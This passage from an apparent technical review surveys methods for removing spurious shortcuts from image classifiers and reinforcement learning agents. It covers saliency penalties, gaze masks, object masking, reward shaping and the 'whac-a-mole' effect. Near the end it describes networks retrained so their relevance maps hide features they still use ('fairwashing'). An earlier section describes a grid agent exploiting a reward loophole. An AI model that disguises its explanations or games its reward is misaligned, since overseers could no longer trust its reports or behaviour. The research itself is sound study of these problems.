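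For example, suppose that 75% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without a drain. A score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain is what one would expect from the drain alone, so the adjustment lowers it to 0.5. A score of 0.4 for a patient without a drain is higher than the expected 0.25, so the adjustment raises it to 0.67, and the second patient now ranks above the first.

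This adjustment raised the AUROC on misleading images to 0.73, but lowered it from nearly 1 to 0.73 on images where the drain was a reliable cue. On a score that combines the two, the adjusted classifier got 0.73, while DFR got 0.56 without the adjustment and 0.62 with it. Kina and Petersen proposed the adjustment themselves. Its practical drawback is that somebody has to know whether each new image contains the cue.

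The right-reason penalty did less well in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a controlled comparison by Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026). They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and used a coloured square, the type of background or an overall colour cast as the cue. They tested the classifiers on images where the cue was random. Methods that penalised relevance outside the clothing, or trained the maps to match its outline, raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on average. Training on pictures with the background removed raised it by up to 4.8 points, mostly when the cue was a square or a background that a mask could remove.

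The methods that acted on the maps put up to 14 percentage points more of the relevance on the clothing, but the gains in accuracy were modest, so a more sensible map is weak evidence that a classifier will generalise better. Even these gains are probably overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the test with random cues. When the training data contained no spurious cue, none of the methods produced a noteworthy improvement. When there was a strong cue, the gains often came with lower accuracy on images where the cue still held.

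A method's success on one dataset is a poor predictor of its success on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods. DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, the standard test with birds on land and water backgrounds, but the second lowest on NICO++, another image collection. Simple reweighting, simple resampling and Group DRO were among the most consistent methods.

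Bell and colleagues suggest measuring how much a cue matters before choosing a correction. Developers train one classifier in the ordinary way and another that gives more weight to small groups, then calculate

K = log(probability of the right answers in the worst group under the reweighted classifier / the same probability under the ordinary classifier)

A high K means the cue makes the task much harder for the ordinary classifier. K was 2.39 for a hair-colour task based on CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.01 for ImageNetBG, a test of reliance on backgrounds. On ImageNetBG, the ordinary classifier was about equally accurate in every group, and the 22 methods had similar worst-group accuracies. Bell and colleagues also tried picking a method for a new dataset by its results on the benchmark with the closest K. On five of eight datasets, this gave higher worst-group accuracy than picking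 the method that did best on average.

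## Can reinforcement learning agents be corrected in the same way?

Researchers have tried to correct agents with masks, human gaze and the agents' own relevance maps, but there is less evidence that this removes reliance on a particular cue than there is for classifiers. The clearest tests come from behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded expert actions, much as a classifier learns from labelled images. Most tests of online agents, which learn from their own play, measured how fast the agents learned or how well they coped with new backgrounds. No published study seems to have trained an online agent with a penalty on its LRP relevance.

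### Why agents are harder to correct

A right-reason penalty for a classifier relies on a fixed set of correctly labeled images, so people need to draw each mask only once. An online agent's training data change with its policy, so after a correction people may have to draw masks for situations that never came up before. The agent also learns from a reward that may arrive many steps later, rather than from labels giving the right action.

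The values that the agent learns to predict also move. In Q-learning, the target for an action value is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The Q in this target comes from the network itself or a recent copy of it. Suppose that r is 0, γ is 0.9 and the network gives the best next action a value of 10, so the target is 9. If a penalty on a cue in the next state lowers that value to 8, the target falls to 7.2, even if nobody marked anything in the current state. A classifier's labels stay the same when developers add a penalty.

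Masks also take more work to make. A watermark may always be in the same corner, but a ball moves from frame to frame, so someone has to mark it in thousands of frames or use software that tracks it. A cue can also be misleading in some states and useful in others. In Gajcin and Dusparic's traffic experiment, the agent had to ignore the car ahead at a red light but not at a green one.

### Causal confusion in cloned policies

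Behavioural cloning avoids most of these difficulties because the recordings are fixed and each frame comes with the expert's action. However, a cloned policy can mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a policy that learns to drive from video showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on. With the dashboard masked, it would have to learn from the road.

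Suppose the recording has 1,000 frames, including five stops of 40 frames each, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it is right 99% of the time. When the policy drives the car itself, the light is off at the start, so it never brakes.

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes the same mistake in terms of probabilities. In the recordings, the probability of braking when the brake light is on is close to 1. If someone switched the light on by hand, the probability of braking would be no higher than usual. An online agent would probably not keep this shortcut for long, because waiting for its own brake light would make it crash and lose reward. Online learning is less likely to correct reliance on the opponent's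 paddle in Pong, because the paddle follows the ball however the agent plays.

To study the problem under controlled conditions, de Haan and colleagues printed a number on the screen of three Atari games to show the player's previous action. Experts often repeat an action, so the number helps to predict the next one. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without the number. In Pong, the policy trained with the number predicted expert actions better in held-out recordings but earned less reward when it played. They also cite a driving experiment in which adding the car's past positions to the input improved predictions of the expert's actions, but the car covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. Accuracy on held-out demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to whether a correction has worked.

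Their own correction uses intervention tests, not relevance maps. They compress each Atari frame into 30 or 50 numbers that ideally represent separate features, and train one network to act with random subsets of them hidden. They then play episodes with different subsets, use linear regression to estimate how each feature affects the total reward, and keep the features that increase it. The regression needs only one weight per feature, so they don't have to test every subset, of which there are about a billion for 30 features.

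In Pong and the driving game UpNDown, the corrected policy did as well as one trained on compressed frames without the number. When the researchers varied the features that the method had rejected in Pong, the number changed while the ball and paddles stayed the same. This is good evidence that the correction removed a known cue. However, the method has to try out policies that may be bad, which could be dangerous in a real car.

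### OREO: hiding whole objects

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) presents OREO, a method that works from recordings alone. It hides random objects during training so that the policy cannot depend on any one of them. A separate network first learns to assign each patch of a frame one of 512 codes, and patches that look alike tend to receive the same code. While the policy trains, OREO drops each code with 50% probability, which blanks out every patch that has it. Ordinary dropout removes units independently, so if the printed number covered four units, dropout would hide all four only one time in 16. OREO would hide them half the time if they shared a code.

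On 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on screen, OREO raised the mean score from 73.2% to 105.6% and the median from 44.1% to 51.2%, where 0% is random play and 100% is human play. In Pong, the score rose from 3.2 to 14.2. OREO scored lower than ordinary cloning only in Asterix and Breakout. It is as likely to hide the ball as the number showing the previous action, so it encourages the policy to use every object instead of identifying the misleading one.

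The same study found that a policy cloned from ordinary Pong relied on the score display, a cue nobody had planted, and did badly when the researchers covered it. A policy trained with the display covered could play whether or not the display was visible.

### GABRIL: using human gaze as a mask

People usually look at the things they need for a decision, so recording their gaze gives a rough mask without anyone having to draw it. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) uses such masks to train cloned policies. The mask for each frame has a blurred spot where the player was looking and fainter, slightly wider spots for gaze in nearby frames. In Atari, gaze one frame away counts 0.7 times as much as current gaze, and gaze two frames away counts 0.49 times. The mask includes gaze from later frames because people often look at an object shortly before it matters.

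The training loss is

L = cloning loss + λ · mean (A − g)²

where g is the gaze mask and A is a map of the network's activations. To make A, the method averages the absolute activations at each position in the last convolutional layer, applies a softmax and enlarges the result to the size of the frame. The policy needs no gaze data once it has finished training.

A right-reason penalty acts on how inputs affect the output, but this loss acts only on activations, so later layers could still rely heavily on a weak activation at a spurious cue. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the policy would be robust to spurious cues if gaze never depended on them and if the network's features could be fully reconstructed from the gaze mask. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. Experts get distracted, and a policy needs more information than where the player looked.

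They recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games, then trained eight policies per game with each method, both on the normal screen and with the previous action printed on it as a number. One method, GRIL, trains the network to predict gaze as well as actions. Another, GMD, uses gaze to decide where to apply dropout. The table gives each method's average gain over ordinary behavioral cloning. The last column shows how much lower each method's scores were with the number than without it, averaged over the games.

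| Method | Gain over cloning, normal screen | Gain over cloning, number on screen | Drop caused by the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| GRIL | 5.2% | 12.8% | 25% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% | 25% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% | 31% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 22% |

GABRIL made policies less vulnerable to a known cue, but not immune to it. In the shooting game DemonAttack, its score fell from 1,123 to 437 when the number was present. OREO's advantage over ordinary cloning seems to come from better play in general, since the number lowered both methods' scores by about as much. Combining GABRIL with GMD produced gains of 22.7% on the normal screen and 32.7% with the number, larger than either method achieved alone.

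The headline figures for GABRIL, 179% in Atari and 76% in CARLA, a driving simulator, are how much larger its gain over cloning was than the gains of other methods, not how much scores rose. If another method improved on cloning by 10%, a gain 179% larger would be 27.9%.

The abstract gives 179% as GABRIL's advantage over "other baselines", and the introduction gives it as the advantage over the next best method. The Atari results in the table show smaller differences. With the number on screen, GABRIL's gain is 51% larger than GMD's, and on the normal screen GABRIL ties with OREO. Compared with GRIL, which also adds a gaze term to the loss, GABRIL's gain is 150% larger on the normal screen and 112% larger with the number.

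In CARLA, GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2% on routes from the demonstrations and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. If these gains are 76% larger than the next best method's, that method improved on cloning by a little under 5%. The researchers trained only one model per method on the driving data, so chance may account for some of the difference. They chose driving tasks with a high risk of causal confusion, but the tests changed the weather and lighting rather than removing a known cue.

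A policy that sees several past frames can infer the previous action from them and repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not design GABRIL for such policies, and a gaze mask is unlikely to solve the problem, because the cue to the previous action may be the movement of an object that the policy needs as input.

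Later studies have used similar methods in robotics. In *GazeAct* (2026), a weak gaze penalty (λ = 0.001) improved a robot's success on every task, but a strong one (λ = 10) reduced it below the baseline. Real gaze also worked better than artificial substitutes, which suggests that the benefit comes from where people look and not just from concentrating the policy on a small area. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that gaze improved performance by 6.1% after 10,000 training steps and 7.6% after 20,000.

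*AutoFocus-IL* (2025) replaces the eye tracker with a vision-language model that picks out the important objects. It reports better results than gaze-based methods in CARLA, including in a version with an added confounder. The vision-language model may miss a change in an object's state, such as a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing.

*Where Not to Learn* (2026) comes closer to a right-reason penalty. It trains an agent to operate a phone and penalises the agent when the parts of the screen that best explain its output do not match the area marked as relevant. This agent also learns from recorded examples rather than from its own trial and error.

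### EXPAND: marking what matters during play

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, collect human explanations while an online agent is learning. Their method is called EXPAND, and it works as follows:

1. Every few episodes, a trainer watches a recording of the agent's play and labels some of its actions good or bad.
2. The trainer also marks the objects that matter for the decision. Software detects and tracks objects, so the trainer can often just deselect the irrelevant ones.
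3. The program makes several copies of each frame in which everything outside the marked boxes is blurred by different amounts.
4. The agent learns from the game's rewards and from the trainer's labels, using both the original and the blurred frames. A good action should have the highest value, and a bad one should have a lower value than the best alternative.
5. An extra penalty grows when the agent's action values differ between the original and blurred frames.

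Suppose the agent values two actions at 3 and 1 on the original frame, and at 2 and 1 when the background is blurred. The values change by 0.5 on average, so the penalty pushes the agent to depend less on the background. The agent can still use anything inside the boxes.

In most experiments, a program took the trainer's place. In Pong and a simple taxi game, EXPAND reached nearly optimal play with 35% less experience than methods that used only the good and bad labels. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than one of those methods. Guan and colleagues also had people train agents on a driving game in 30-minute sessions. The trainers gave an average of 2,026 labels when they drew boxes and 2,405 when they didn't, so drawing boxes took little extra time. The agents also learned faster with the boxes.

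These experiments measured how quickly agents learned the original games, not whether they had stopped using a particular cue. In Pong, the program marked the ball and both paddles as relevant. EXPAND therefore did nothing to discourage the agent from following its opponent's paddle, the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues later found. People could easily make the same mistake, because the opponent's paddle looks relevant to anyone who knows the game.

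Guan and colleagues also tried a method closer to a right-reason penalty. It penalised differences between the agent's attention map and the trainer's boxes. With it, the agent did not learn a usable policy in any of the five games. Guan and colleagues suggest that matching the boxes conflicted with earning reward, and that this kind of penalty may not suit deep reinforcement learning, which is unstable. They tested only one version, as a comparison for their own method, so the failure does not rule out relevance penalties for online agents.

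### SGQN: letting the agent's own map decide

Saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN) need no human trainer. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, make a relevance map of the agent's action value during training, keep the top 2% or 5% of pixels and black out the rest. They then add a consistency loss:

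(Q(full image) − Q(masked image))²

This loss encourages the agent to base its estimate on the pixels with the highest values in its own map. A second loss trains the network to predict the map from an altered copy of the image, such as one blended with an unrelated photograph, which encourages it to recognise the important pixels even when the scene looks different.

The researchers trained agents to control simulated bodies against a fixed background, then tested them with videos in the background. SGQN averaged 906 points, while the next best methods averaged 836. In a harder test that also replaced the ground and shadows, it averaged 748, while the next best method averaged 468. Either loss alone gave fewer than 400 points in the harder test, so combining them was important. SGQN also did better on average in two robot tasks with new colours and textures, although it did worse than every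 other method in one of the six test settings.

These tests all changed the appearance of the scene, but none checked whether the agent had stopped using a known cue that indicated the right action in training. The harder test replaced shadows, which move with the body and could serve as a cue, but it replaced the background and the ground at the same time.

SGQN might entrench a shortcut, because nobody tells the agent which pixels it should use. Suppose a Pong agent estimates value as w₁·ball + w₂·opponent. In training, both inputs and the correct value equal 1, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the data. The mask keeps only the input with more relevance. If the weights are 0.3 for the ball and 0.7 for the opponent, the masked estimate is 0.7 and the consistency loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The agent can reduce this loss to zero by giving all the weight to the opponent. If the ball had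 started with the larger weight, the same loss would have removed the shortcut.

Bertoin and colleagues discuss a related concern, that the first maps are close to random. They argue that a random selection of pixels usually preserves enough information to estimate the value, and that the ordinary Q-learning loss keeps moving the estimates towards the right values. The consistency loss then only selects among solutions that fit about equally well. This reasonably explains why poor early maps don't necessarily prevent learning. But when a spurious cue is as informative as the core feature, the solutions that fit about equally well include the shortcut.

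The choice of map is another concern because SGQN's maps came from guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues found to behave much like an edge detector. The maps may therefore have highlighted the body's outline partly because it stood out in the image. That would help against new backgrounds but not against a spurious cue with a clear outline, such as a paddle.

Other online methods also rely on information from the agent's own training instead of human masks:

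- *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a consistency loss like SGQN's to both original and altered images.
- *SliceOps* (2023) gives an agent that manages a mobile network extra reward when a few inputs account for most of its decision, whether or not they are the right inputs.
- *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) compares similar states that led to different rewards and directs attention to the features that distinguish them. This could expose a cue that sometimes fails in training, but probably not one that always accompanies the core feature.
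- Li, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use each input's contribution to the estimated value to weight the updates to the policy. They note that explainable methods "seldom use state attributions to assist training".

Researchers have so far used LRP on agents mainly for diagnosis, as Beylier and colleagues do. Training an agent with an LRP penalty would pose an extra difficulty because total relevance grows with the action value. A cue with a fifth of the relevance receives 0.2 when the action value is 1, and 2 once the agent has learned to expect 10. A penalty on squared relevance would therefore grow a hundredfold even though the cue's share is unchanged. Developers could penalise the share instead, but they would still have to decide which objects to mark and in which states.

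### OCCAM: blacking out the background

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) tests online agents on a known cue. Its method, OCCAM, detects the objects on the screen and blacks out everything else before the agent sees the image. The simplest version keeps each object's appearance. Others replace objects with white boxes, shade the boxes by type of object, or put each type in a separate image. The paper compares these agents with one that saw the whole screen and one that received only a list of object properties, such as positions. All the agents learned on ordinary Pong, and the table gives their scores on that game and two altered versions of it.

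| What the agent receives | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes as the ball approaches the agent | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole screen | 21 | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Objects on black | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| White boxes | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Separate image for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The masked agents relied much less on the opponent's paddle, even though it was visible throughout training and they had no instruction to ignore it. Blüml and colleagues suggest this happened because convolutional networks tend to combine nearby features, and the ball is the object that touches the agent's paddle. This cannot fully explain the result, because the agent that saw the whole screen also used a convolutional network. Results varied between training runs, especially for the agents that saw white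 boxes or separate images. Still, the experiment shows that changing the input can discourage a shortcut without removing the cue.

Blacking out the background can also remove a core feature. In Riverraid, the player flies along a river and has to avoid the banks, which the masks hide. Masked agents still scored about 8,000 points, slightly more than the agent that saw the river, apparently because they had learned the river's course by playing. When the researchers changed the river's layout, the masked agents' scores fell to between 2,700 and 2,900 points, while the unmasked agent scored 6,700. The masks had encouraged a new shortcut that the scores in the original game did not reveal.

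### ITERS: correcting the reward

When an agent exploits a loophole, changing what it sees may not help. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method that corrects the reward instead. ITERS periodically shows a user the agent's highest-scoring episodes. The user marks any unwanted behaviour and explains which feature, action or rule makes it unwanted. ITERS then creates 10,000 variations of the marked sequence by randomising everything the explanation does not cover. It trains a network to recognise the behaviour and penalises the agent whenever the network detects it.

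In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step forward, but lost none for turning, so it learned to turn on the spot. A simulated user marked sequences of four turns. With an average of 3 marked sequences, the agent performed about as well as one trained on the correct reward. A stock-ordering task needed about 4 marked sequences, and a driving task, in which the user objected to frequent lane changes, needed about 123.

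ITERS depends on the user seeing something wrong in the agent's behaviour. It would probably not help with a Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle, because in ordinary play this looks almost the same as following the ball.

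## Does penalising a shortcut remove it or move it?

A correction can remove one shortcut and leave the model more dependent on another. For example, consider a model that predicts w₁c + w₂s + w₃t, where c is a core feature and s and t are spurious cues. In training, all three inputs always equal the right answer, which is 1 or −1, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Of these, the weights with the smallest sum of squares are one third each. If a developer discovers s and forbids the model to use it, the weights on c and t that minimise this sum rise to one half each.

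The table gives the model's predictions when the right answer is 1.

| What reverses in use | Original model | s forbidden | s and t forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only s | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Only t | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Both s and t | −1/3 | 0 | 1 |

When only s is reversed, the correction raises the prediction from one third to 1. It also helps when both s and t are reversed, because the original model leans towards the wrong answer. But it makes the model worse when only t is reversed, since the original model still leans towards the right answer and the corrected one is undecided. In the original model, s cancels out t and leaves c to settle the answer. Forbidding s removes that support and also raises the weight on t. A developer who tested the corrected model only with s reversed would miss this and might consider the problem solved.

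### Correcting for one cue out of two

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found this pattern in image classifiers and named it after the arcade game in which one mole pops up as the player hits another. Each picture in their UrbanCars dataset combines a car, a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The classifier must classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, and neither matches in only 0.25%.

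The table gives accuracy in per cent, calculated from the gaps the study reports. Group DRO and DFR need group labels, which here record the background, the object or both.

| Training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
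| Group DRO, both labels | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| DFR, background labels | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| DFR, object labels | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |

When given labels for only one cue, Group DRO and DFR both made the classifier more accurate when that cue was misleading and less accurate when the other cue was. The effect was much larger for Group DRO, which retrained the whole network, than for DFR, which retrained only the last layer. Correcting for one cue still helped somewhat when both were misleading, as it does in the three-input model.

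Labels for both cues solved most of the problem. Even with them, group DRO was slightly less accurate than ordinary training on pictures where only the background was misleading. This doesn't show up in the study's measure, which subtracts a classifier's accuracy on typical pictures, because group DRO was also less accurate on those (91.6%, compared with 97.6% for ordinary training).

Methods that guess the labels had a different problem. EIIL infers groups from the behaviour of a briefly trained network, and the cue it found depended on how long that network had been trained. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. With groups inferred after one pass, EIIL scored 91.3% when the background was misleading and 70.8% when the object was. With groups inferred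 after two passes, it scored 74.0% and 88.7%.

Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation picture reduced the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%. The researchers then retrained the last layer on pictures repainted in other styles, a common way to discourage reliance on texture. The watermark remained visible in the repainted pictures and sometimes stood out more. Adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points after ordinary training and by 36 after retraining on the repainted pictures.

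ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the increase amounts to three pictures. Most of the other increases on ImageNet were also small. The evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger, although the researchers planted both cues in that dataset.

Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several last layers on top of one shared network. Each layer learns from pictures with one type of edit, such as a swapped background. Another classifier estimates which type of change a new picture contains and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this scored 94.6% when the background was misleading, 94.0% when the object was and 90.8% when both were. The method doesn't need a label for each picture, but the developers have to know every type of cue and be able to edit it.

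### When covering a cue makes things worse

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi works out exactly when this happens in a simple linear model. A cue is "covered" if the developers randomise it in the training data, for example by swapping backgrounds, so that it no longer predicts the label. The theory assumes that the cues are independent of one another within each class and that all covered cues are randomised in every training example.

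Each feature has a salience, which for logistic regression is log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is how often the feature agrees with the label in training. When the core feature points to the right answer, the model is correct if this margin is positive:

margin = core salience + salience of uncovered cues that agree − salience of uncovered cues that mislead

In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and has a salience of 1.39. Three cues agree with the label 95%, 88% and 60% of the time and have saliences of 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. The table shows some of the resulting margins.

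| Cues covered | Only cue 1 misleads | Only cue 2 misleads | All three mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 2.74 | −3.96 |
| Cue 1 | 3.78 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| Cues 1 and 2 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0.98 |

Covering cue 1 makes the model fail on examples where only cue 2 misleads, because cue 1 had been offsetting cue 2. In general, covering a cue turns a group from right to wrong if the cue agreed with the label in that group and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the cue's salience. The three-input model is the borderline case because, with every salience equal to 1, forbidding s lowers the margin from 1 to exactly 0.

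However, the lowest margin over all groups always rises as developers cover more cues, so worst-group accuracy never falls. They also don't have to cover every cue. In the example, covering cues 1 and 2 is enough because the core feature outweighs cue 3.

Deep networks mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Alavi added a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating to pictures of cats and dogs. Each of these four cues agreed with the label 95% of the time. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on similar pictures and 0% on the worst group. Covering all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

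Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 percentage points in groups where Alavi covered a cue that pointed to the right answer but left a misleading one uncovered. Of all the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. The prediction that failed was for groups where every misleading cue was already covered, where accuracy should not have changed. Accuracy fell by 8.5 points in these groups because the network could not recognise some of the animals and had been relying on the remaining cues to get the right answer.

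A further test used eight cues and covered four of them. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where only the uncovered cues were misleading, so learning to ignore some cues did not teach the network to ignore cues in general.

The effect was smaller with photographs of birds, where the cues were the background and a watermark. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading, and covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% when only the background was misleading. Covering both raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%.

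The theory adds up the effects of separate cues. This fitted the cat and dog experiment closely, but other cues may interact in more complicated ways. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in transformers, describes the interactions between shortcuts as unknown. It suggests that the method may struggle because a single image patch or word can carry information about more than one cue.

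### Faulty edits

Developers increasingly use generative models to edit training images, and a second program, the validator, to check that each edit left the core feature unchanged. Sometimes the validator accepts an edit that changed the core feature. For example, if an edit replaces a landbird with a waterbird but keeps the label "landbird", training on that image teaches the classifier to rely less on the bird.

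Alavi calculates how many such errors the logistic model can tolerate before its worst group fails:

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

Here δ* is the highest tolerable share of faulty edits, p is how often the core feature agrees with the label, R is the total salience of the uncovered cues, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴿ). In the three-cue example, p is 0.8. Covering cues 1 and 2 leaves R = 0.41 and gives a δ* of one third. Covering all three raises δ* to one half.

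The tolerance can vanish if an uncovered cue always matches the label in training and the model has to fit every example perfectly. Suppose a watermark appears on every landbird and on no waterbird, and a faulty edit shows a waterbird with a watermark, labelled "landbird". A model can fit this picture only by giving the watermark more weight than the bird, and the watermark alone fits all the other pictures too. In Alavi's simulation, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Weight decay prevented this, and a single genuine example in which the watermark didn't match the label would give the bird some weight again.

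With the bird photographs, when only the background was covered, making 5% of the edits faulty reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10%. A revised formula that accounts for one class being much rarer than the other gives a tolerance of 3%, but Alavi derived it after seeing the prediction fail.

Alavi's remedy is a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn):

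1. Propose types of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply each type to held-out images and measure how far the model's output moves. Keep the types that move it significantly more than edits known to be irrelevant, such as mirroring the image.
3. Audit a random sample of each remaining type, and discard any type that changes the core feature too often.
4. Retrain the model on edited images, with a penalty if its output changes when the image is edited.
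5. Repeat until no new type passes step 2.

In the bird experiment, one candidate pasted in a bird of the other class. This changed the output strongly, so the candidate passed step 2, but the audit found that all 50 examples checked were faulty. PEEL reached 98.2% worst-group accuracy with the audit and 85.6% without it.

A variant of PEEL proposes edits by comparing pictures the model gets wrong with pictures it confidently gets right. On UrbanCars, it raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1% when it could choose from a library of exact edits made for that dataset, but only to 72.0% with edits from a generative model. On a hair-colour task where the cue was gender, generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% of ordinary training. The editing program was the weak point, since only 14–43% of the accepted edits in the datasets with a background cue changed the type of background.

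### Penalties that also suppress the core feature

Developers who don't know which features are spurious sometimes penalise every feature they aren't sure is legitimate. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies when this works. Its linear models receive known causes of the answer, other causes that nobody has identified as such, and shortcut variables. The penalty applies to the weights on everything except the known causes.

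This worked when the shortcut was correlated only with the known causes, because the model could get the same information from them without a penalty. It failed when the shortcut was correlated with the unidentified causes. Suppose the right answer is the sum of two unidentified causes, u₁ + u₂, and a cue s always equals that sum in training. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, is 2 if the model uses u₁ and u₂ but only 1 if it uses s, so it pushes the model towards the shortcut. Among the weights that give the right answer, an L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, is smallest when s has a weight of two thirds and each cause has a weight of one third.

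Hong and colleagues argue that an L2 penalty can only reduce the weight on a shortcut. The penalty cannot increase the penalised weights taken together, but it can increase an individual weight. If the right answer is exactly u and the shortcut s is u plus some noise, training without a penalty gives s no weight, while training with an L2 penalty gives it some. In their own simulation, L2 increased the model's dependence on the shortcut.

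The only penalty that worked throughout the simulations varied with each feature's estimated causal effect on the answer. The researchers had set this estimate to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so they had in effect marked the spurious feature for the method. A right-reason penalty relies on the same kind of knowledge. Weight decay (an L2 penalty) then divides the remaining weight among the unmarked features, which is how t gained weight in the three-input model.

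Stronger penalties did not reliably help. On a language task where negation words were the shortcut, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on those words also made the predictions worse. With coloured handwritten digits, a suitable penalty worked well. In a small neural network, the penalties failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes, possibly because later layers could undo the effect of a penalty on the first layer.

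### When the map changes but the behaviour does not

A correction can also fail because the model keeps using the same cue, even though its relevance map no longer shows it.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, produced this result deliberately. They took trained image classifiers and trained them further with the loss

L = classification loss + λ · (difference between the relevance map and a chosen target)

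Some networks were altered so that their maps highlighted only the edge of the picture. Others swapped the maps for two objects, so that the map for "elephant" highlighted a fire engine. The altered networks lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, and they also produced false maps for pictures not used in training. In a classifier that predicted income, LRP had assigned high relevance to race and sex. After further training, the maps no longer highlighted either, and accuracy was essentially the same.

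Heo and colleagues tested whether the altered networks had changed which pixels they used by perturbing pixels in order of importance. Perturbing them in the order given by the original network's map affected the original and altered networks almost identically. Using the order from the altered network's map did less damage than perturbing pixels at random. The altered network was therefore still using much the same pixels as before, and its map was wrong about which ones mattered.

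Checking with a different type of map helps only sometimes. When the researchers altered one network's LRP maps to highlight the edges, the change worked on 87.5% of pictures, but the network's Grad-CAM maps changed as intended on only 0.8%. When they swapped the elephant and the fire engine in the same network's LRP maps, the two were also swapped in the Grad-CAM maps on 96.5% of pictures.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why such changes are possible. Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants as 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds a third input, tax, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 · income − tax is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the formula without changing any score. The weights become 0.9 for gender,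 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. Gender now appears almost irrelevant in a gradient map, but changing an applicant's gender still changes the score by 1.8.

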